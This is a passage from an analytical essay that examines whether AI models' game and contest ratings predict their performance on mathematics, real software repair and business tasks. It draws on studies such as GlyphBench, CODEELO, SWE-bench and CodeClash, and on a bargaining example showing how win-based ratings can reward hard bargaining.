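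The results also depended on the prompts, which included hints for Snake that GPT-4o had written to encourage mathematical reasoning, such as measuring the distance to the nearest apple along the grid. Snake training raised the mathematics average from 47.7% to 49.4% with the hints, but only to 48.0% without them, so most of this small gain depended on prompts that already contained some mathematics.

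Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, made a better-matched comparison by training three copies of Qwen3.5-4B with the same method and settings, one on 100 game tasks, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. The games included mazes, dungeon exploration, arcade games and survival games, all drawn as grids of text symbols. They then tested the copies on Reasoning Gym, which automatically generates puzzles in subjects such as algebra, logic and graphs. The original model solved 56.0% of the puzzles, the code-trained copy 59.0%, the mathematics-trained copy 62.3% and the game-trained copy 63.5%.

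The game-trained copy scored 1.2 points higher than the mathematics-trained copy, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0. That interval accounts for chance variation in the test but not in the training, and the researchers trained each copy only once. The lead appeared when the limit was about 32,000 tokens per answer. At 16,000 tokens the difference was too small to show which copy was better, and at 2,000 and 8,000 the mathematics-trained copy did better. The game-trained copy also had more varied training material, because the games can generate new levels while the mathematics-trained copy kept seeing the same 100 problems.

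Much of the improvement may come from finishing more answers within the 32,000-token limit. The original model hit that limit on 22.6% of its answers, and the game-trained copy hit it on 6.5%. If slightly under half of the extra finished answers were correct, they would account for the whole 7.4-point gain. Training on mathematics and code also shortened the answers. A model that reaches its conclusion sooner is more useful, but it isn't necessarily better at planning.

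Game training made no clear difference on harder and more practical work. The table compares the original model with the game-trained copy. MathArena consists of contest problems, and the two SWE-bench tests involve repairing real software.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, 16,000-token limit | 54.2 | 62.6 | +7.4 to +9.3 |
| MathArena | 78.6 | 78.4 | −2.5 to +2.2 |
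| SWE-bench Verified | 9.6 | 7.2 | −4.8 to 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 576 tasks | 8.0 | 8.9 | −1.6 to +3.3 |

The MathArena result fits the pattern in SPIRAL. SPIRAL's base models were poor at contest mathematics and gained a lot from game training, while Qwen3.5-4B was already good at it and gained nothing. The models in all these experiments were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so game training could affect a leading model differently.

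### People who play chess

Psychologists have asked the same two questions about people. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne et al., 2016), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The correlation was 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. Range restriction may explain some of that drop, since ranked players are a more select group. They have also studied and practised a great deal, and differences in practice probably account for more of the gap between serious players.

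The evidence that chess lessons improve schoolwork is disputed. Sala and Gobet found in a 2016 review that children who took chess lessons tended to improve more at mathematics than children who did not, but few of the studies had given the comparison group another new activity. In 2017 they ran two experiments in which some children learned chess, others learned draughts or Go, and a third group had only their usual lessons. The groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem-solving afterwards. The mathematics and code copies in *GlyphBench* serve the same purpose as the draughts and Go lessons, because without them any benefit of extra training would look like a benefit of games.

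Chess ratings could be an even weaker guide to other abilities for models than for people. A model can train on 15 billion positions, more than any person has time to study, and it can learn chess without the everyday skills that every grandmaster also learns, such as reading, talking and managing daily life.

### Why transfer does not make a rating predictive

Transfer occurs when training a model on a game changes its performance on other tasks. A game rating predicts performance on other tasks only if the models that are better at the game also tend to be better at those tasks. Either can happen without the other. For example, two skills can correlate across models because newer models are better at both, even if training on one skill doesn't improve the other.

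*Game2Real-Bench* (2026) found that, across 25 models that read images, scores on toy games correlated strongly with scores on real-world visual tasks. The researchers then put a solved game problem in the prompt before a real-world one. Several models got better at reasoning about constraints, but performance consistently got worse on tasks that depend on seeing fine detail. The strong correlation therefore did not guarantee that a solved game problem would help with real-world tasks, though one example in a prompt is a much weaker intervention than training.

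The opposite case matters more for leaderboards. In the earlier example of five invented models, chess and coding ranks correlated at 0.8. Suppose the company behind E, the weakest model, trains it on chess, and its coding also improves slightly.

| Model | Chess rating before | Chess rating after | Coding score before | Coding score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1400 | 1400 | 71% | 71% |
| B | 1100 | 1100 | 78% | 78% |
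| C | 900 | 900 | 52% | 52% |
| D | 600 | 600 | 55% | 55% |
| E | 200 | 1500 | 30% | 33% |

Training on chess improved E's coding, but E now ranks first at chess and still last at coding. The sum of the squared rank differences rises from 4 to 24, and the rank correlation falls from 0.8 to −0.2, so chess is no longer a useful guide to coding.

With many models, the damage depends on how unevenly companies train for the game. Suppose ratings and coding scores have a Pearson correlation of r before anyone does so. Game-specific training then adds a different amount to each rating, unrelated to the model's other abilities, and these additions have a standard deviation k times that of the original ratings. The new correlation is

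r′ = r / √(1 + k²).

If r is 0.8, the correlation falls to 0.72 when k is 0.5, to 0.57 when k is 1, and to 0.36 when k is 2. A little transfer raises it only slightly. Suppose k is 1, and every addition that raises a rating by one original standard deviation also raises the coding score by a tenth of a standard deviation. The correlation is then 0.63 instead of 0.57, still well below 0.8.

If training on a game raised every company's rating by the same number of points, the correlation between game ratings and general capability would not change. It could also hold under uneven training if the companies with the best general models trained the most on games. It falls most when a company with a weaker model concentrates on the game. So a correlation measured before companies started competing for a game's leaderboard needs to be measured again afterwards.

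## Contests that resemble real work

Chess ratings may be a poor guide to work because chess has so little in common with it. Programming contests, simulated markets and negotiations are more like paid work, so ratings from them should predict it better. There is enough evidence to check this for programming, but much less for business and negotiation. In programming, resemblance does help, but mainly when a test requires the same steps as the job, and a test that merely involves code can be a bad guide.

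### Programming-contest ratings

People on the programming site Codeforces solve algorithm problems in timed contests and receive ratings on an Elo-like scale. AI companies quote Codeforces ratings for their models because the ratings show how a model compares with human programmers. *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard way to calculate these ratings for models.

Outsiders can't reliably grade answers to Codeforces problems because the site keeps its test cases private and about 30% of the problems have more than one correct output. Quan and colleagues therefore had a bot submit the models' programs to Codeforces, which judged them as it judges people's. They used 387 problems from 54 contests held between May and November 2024, excluding the hardest division. Each model had up to eight attempts at a problem and, as a person would, lost points for failed attempts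 before a successful one. They applied no time penalty because they assumed a model would submit within the first minute.

The points put the model in position m among the people in that contest. Its rating r is the number that satisfies

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400)),

where rᵢ is the rating of person i. Each term is the Elo formula's chance that person i beats a player rated r, so the sum is the number of people one would expect to finish ahead of the model. Suppose the model comes 200th in a contest with 1,000 people, all rated 1400. Each of them must then have a 20% chance of beating it. Those are odds of 4 to 1 in the model's favour, which put it 241 points above them, at 1641.

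In January 2025, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rating, 1578, and beat nearly 90% of human participants. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview reached 1261, around the 60th percentile. Most of the other models ranked in the bottom quarter. The top two were early reasoning models, and current models are far stronger.

A contest problem is self-contained, and its answer is a new program that nobody has to maintain, but software engineers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote. *FAIR* (2025) states that Codeforces ratings rarely bring benefits in real software development, but it cites other work for this claim and does not test it.

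### Contest problems and real repositories

SWE-bench Verified is the usual test of work on existing software. It contains 500 problems that users reported in 12 Python projects. The model gets the project's whole codebase and has to change it so that the project's tests pass.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) showed that this skill can improve a great deal while contest skill stays the same. The paper compared seven public models, which other teams had trained on records of agents repairing software, with the models they started from. The contest scores come from LiveCodeBench, the set of contest problems that Kolasani and colleagues compared with chess. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

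| Trained model | SWE-bench before | SWE-bench after | LiveCodeBench before | LiveCodeBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 23.0 | 42.2 | 61.0 | 60.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 7.0 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 25.2 |
| Skywork-SWE | 7.0 | 38.0 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | 7.0 | 37.2 | 28.2 | 25.8 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | 7.0 | 34.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | 1.8 | 19.0 | 15.2 | 17.3 |
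| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 1.8 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 6.7 |

SWE-agent-LM-32B scores slightly lower than its starting model on contest problems but solves about six times as many repository problems. Across all ten models (these seven and the three they came from), the rank correlation between contest and repository scores is 0.43. The 95% interval, about −0.27 to 0.83, is too narrow because the ten models belong to only three families and so are not independent.

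The repository gains may not reflect better general programming ability either. Shibaev and colleagues wrote three further tests using Django, the project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified, and ran them without agent tools. Six of the seven trained models got worse at finishing half-written functions, and six got worse at repairing broken ones. Much of what they had learned was presumably how to navigate a repository with a particular set of tools. A company can therefore train a model as narrowly for a work-like test as for chess, which makes the score a less useful guide to other work.

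*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on whether tests that more closely resemble real work predict better among models not singled out for special training. The paper examines how to predict which base model will make the best coding agent after further training, using ten base models whose finished versions could be scored on SWE-bench Verified. HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the finished models' scores. For RepoBench, which asks a model to complete code using other files from the same repository, the correlation was 0.83. With ten models, a correlation of −0.39 could easily be chance, but HumanEval was clearly no help in choosing a base model.

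They then built three tests from successful repairs by leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. For each repair, they reran the project's own tests after every code change to find the first change that made them pass. They gave each base model everything that had happened before that change. One test measured the probability the base model gave to the successful change, a second had it choose between that change and failed alternatives, and a third gave it 16 attempts to write a change that worked. The correlations with the finished models' scores were 0.96, 0.90 and 0.99, respectively.

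The second and third tests used problems from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark they were meant to predict, which inflates their results. The first used a different benchmark. When Yu and colleagues averaged the probabilities over every step of a repair, instead of using only the decisive step, that correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.92. These are all tests, not contests, but they suggest which features of the job a contest organiser should copy. Sharing a programming language is not enough, since HumanEval and SWE-bench both use Python and this alone did not make HumanEval scores predict SWE-bench scores.

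One realistic test may not predict another well. *EDIT-Bench* (2025) uses changes that people asked for while programming, and its scores correlated with SWE-bench at only 0.32 across 17 models (95% interval about −0.19 to 0.69). *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared neighbouring entries at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and could not reliably separate any of the 29 pairs. The benchmark therefore does not establish an order at the top for contest ratings to predict. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, and Claude Fable 5 solved 95.0% of that test but 80.0% of the harder SWE-bench Pro.

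Rankings from everyday use avoid the ceiling. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), from the company behind Chatbot Arena, covers 69 models and more than a million sessions with coding agents. On 22 November, its top three models were Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in Game Arena, was outside the top five. Sonnet 5.5 ranked far higher in both coding sessions and tax work than in games, where it had the lowest overall rating of the seven models in the tax comparison.

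### Writing a program to play the game

Some contests combine a game with software work by having each model write a program that plays for it. In Yang, Lieret and colleagues' *CodeClash* (2025), two models compete in a tournament of 15 rounds. In each round, each model has up to 30 turns to edit its program, and the two programs then play each other 1,000 times. The program that wins more games wins the round. Before the next round, each model receives the records of play. Otherwise, it has access only to what it wrote into its own files in earlier rounds. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments across six games, including tank battles, poker and Core War, in which programs fight inside a shared block of computer memory.

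The table gives the overall rating and the ratings for three of the games.

| Model | Overall | Battlesnake | Core War | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1470 | 1641 | 1248 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1339 | 1199 | 1599 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1357 | 1348 | 1277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1253 | 1339 | 1233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 1369 | 926 | 1429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1115 | 1043 | 978 |
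| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 833 | 1170 | 886 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 860 | 929 | 945 |

In all six games, the models had to write and improve a program that played for them, but the results still depended a good deal on the game. GPT-5 mini, for example, came second at poker and last at Core War. The rank correlation between pairs of games averages 0.61, about the same as the estimates for games that models play themselves.

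CodeClash's overall ranking agrees fairly well with SWE-bench. The benchmark's site, SWE-bench (2025), reported results for several of these models using the same simple agent software as CodeClash. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were level at around 65%, GPT-5 mini was about five points lower, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved between 50% and 60%. Comparing each of the two leaders with each of the other three models gives six pairs, and CodeClash ranks five of them in the same order.

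The exception is o3, whose CodeClash rating implies it would win 67% of tournaments against Sonnet 4. Vals AI, which tests models independently, also found o3 modest at repairing software, with a score of 49.8% on SWE-bench. Based on its rating, GPT-5 should win 69% of tournaments against Sonnet 4, although the two were equally good at repairing software.

o3's success is odd, because it did not work like a good engineer. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the records and found that in almost 80% of rounds, nothing o3 had seen or tested justified the changes it made. It checked whether a change worked in only about one round in five. But it changed just 51 lines a round on average, against more than 400 for the Claude models, and small edits may have been less likely to break a program that already worked.

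Claude Sonnet 4.5, the winner of CodeClash, tested its changes in 56% of rounds but left more than 30 new files per tournament, most of which it never used again. These files didn't count against the model because CodeClash scores only the program's results, but an employer would have to pay someone to clean them up.

Yang and colleagues also report that even Sonnet 4.5 won less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss, compared with 71% of all rounds. They interpret this as a failure to adapt. But the same two models play each other for all 15 rounds, so the lower win rate could equally arise because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent.

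Programs written by people were a harder test. On a ladder of 58 human-written programs for a robot game, Sonnet 4.5 beat opponents up to 43rd place, and GPT-5 reached 201st of 264 at Core War. These results treat first place as the top of the ladder, because only then does the models' order fit the tournament, but the paper's text calls GPT-5 mini's 57th and 260th places the best results. Using agent software with more tools moved models by at most two places, so the choice of agent software mattered less here than it does in chess. The models date from 2025, and their successors program much better.

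*CATArena* (Fu, Ding et al., 2025) ran a similar contest over four rounds of Gomoku, poker, chess and bridge, in which agents could also read their rivals' programs. The same agents tried to speed up code from real GitHub projects, but all scored between 0.00 and 0.02 in the first round, so those scores can't show which agents are better engineers. Scores varied more on OIBench, a test of writing fast algorithms. For six agents built with the same simple software, the rank correlation between average first-round game score and OIBench score was −0.18. Six agents are too few to rule out a strong relation in either direction.

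An agent's first attempt poorly predicted how much it would improve in later rounds. Alibaba's Qwen3 began at 0.10 on OIBench, level with the weakest agents, and finished near the top at 0.43. Among the six agents built with the same simple software, Claude wrote the strongest chess program at the start, with a win rate of 0.90, then lost ground. Fu and colleagues ran each full sequence only once, so some of these changes are probably due to luck. Still, most software goes through many versions, and a rating based on the first one doesn't measure how well an agent improves its work.

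A model that chooses every move itself needs other skills. For its SnakeBench benchmark, the ARC Prize foundation had 50 models play 2,800 games in which they steered snakes around a ten-by-ten grid. Both players moved at the same time, and a player lost if its snake hit a wall or any snake's body. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest rating, 1825, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 1801, and together they won 78% of their games. Most of the other models lost track of their own snake's position and crashed.

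Battlesnake in CodeClash is much the same game as SnakeBench, but the model writes a program to play it, and the program reads and stores the coordinates. Models lose at SnakeBench mostly because they misread the grid, while they lose at Battlesnake because they wrote a bad program or misread the results. The Battlesnake rating should therefore be the better guide to software work, but the published ratings can't confirm this because the two contests used different generations of models.

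### Simulated markets

Business simulations may offer the same advantage for commercial work. In Vending-Bench Arena, from Andon Labs, models run competing vending machines at one location and try to make the most money. This is more like running a shop than poker is, but the customers are simulated and buy according to programmed rules. Finding out whether the ranking predicts retail performance would require comparing it with how the same models do in a real shop.

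Shadarevian and colleagues, who generated the 50 new betting games, open their paper by warning that skill at well-known games "may not cleanly transfer" to the setting a deployer cares about. They did the study partly because of this concern, but most of their results suggest that skill does transfer.

The ranking from the betting games carried over to six games of other kinds, including a market and a negotiation. This may have happened simply because stronger models are better at everything. To check, the researchers controlled for each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a measure of general capability. The partial rank correlation between the betting games and the six new games was still 0.90, though with ten models the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. If skill at familiar games were different from skill at other games, games that resemble well-known versions of poker should also have matched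 the overall ranking more or less closely than the rest did. The researchers found no sign of this after controlling for the games' complexity.

The tournament ratings also carried over almost one for one to games against opponents that were not language models. Three models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games, and a computer played them exactly as written. A player rated one chip per game higher in the tournament won, on average, 1.10 chips more against these strategies (95% interval 0.76 to 1.41) when it could read them, and 0.92 more (0.24 to 1.58) when it couldn't.

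The researchers scored models on five games they could solve exactly, with 0% for the worst possible result and 100% for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 81% when its opponent's strategy was hidden and essentially 100% once it had read the strategy. Llama 3.3 70B scored 53% in both cases. That difference would matter to a buyer, because much commercial work consists of reading a counterparty's terms and acting on them.

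This is good evidence that strategic skill carries over from one formal game to another, but weaker evidence that it carries over to a deployer's business. Each betting game was a single deal between two players, with a list of legal actions and no memory of earlier deals. Suppliers and customers do business with each other repeatedly and remember how it went last time. Shadarevian and colleagues leave repeated play, larger groups and agentic work for later studies.

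### Losing by being cooperative

A fair-minded model may collect less than a ruthless one at bargaining, depending on the opponents. Suppose two players have to divide 10 chips. A fair player asks for 5 but will settle for 3, while a demanding player insists on 7. Two fair players get 5 each. When a demanding player meets a fair one, the demanding player gets 7 and the fair one gets 3. Two demanding players fail to agree and get nothing.

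If a share q of the opponents are demanding, the average earnings are

demanding player: 7(1 − q)
fair player: 5(1 − q) + 3q = 5 − 2q.

The demanding player earns more than the fair player only when fewer than 40% of opponents are demanding. When 80% are demanding, the fair player averages 3.4 chips and the demanding player averages 1.4.

A rating based on wins would hide this. The demanding player beats every fair player 7 to 3 and draws 0 to 0 with other demanding players, so it never loses and the fair player never wins. The demanding player would therefore have the higher rating in any mixed pool, even one where it earned less than half as much as the fair player. Game Arena's overall rating counts each bargaining match as a win, a draw or a loss, so a model could gain rating points by bargaining so hard that it would lose a company money.

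OpenRouter, a company that sells access to AI models, ran a small demonstration of how differently models behave (Liang 2026, *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*). Eleven models played 30 games in which the last survivor won. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept proposing alliances and telling the others where it was. Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 games and Sonnet won 5.

The results are only weak evidence that being friendly hurt Sonnet's chances. Sonnet won five games, the second-most of the eleven models, and an average player would have won fewer than three. If Grok and Sonnet were equally likely to win each of the 18 games that went to one of them, a split at least as uneven as Grok's 13 to Sonnet's 5 would occur about one time in ten. The models also kept notes from game to game, so the 30 results were not independent. GPT-5.4 killed the most opponents, 38, but won only twice, so aggression didn't guarantee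 success.

Separating disposition from skill requires testing each model individually. An organiser could run a model twice, once with the usual prompt and once with an instruction to maximise its own payoff by any move the rules allow. If its results improved sharply, the first rating largely reflected what it was willing to do. If they barely changed, the model either lacked the skill or wouldn't follow the instruction, and its written reasoning might show which. Shadarevian and colleagues told their models to maximise expected chips in the betting games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. That leaves little room for generosity, so those ratings should reflect skill more than most bargaining ratings do.
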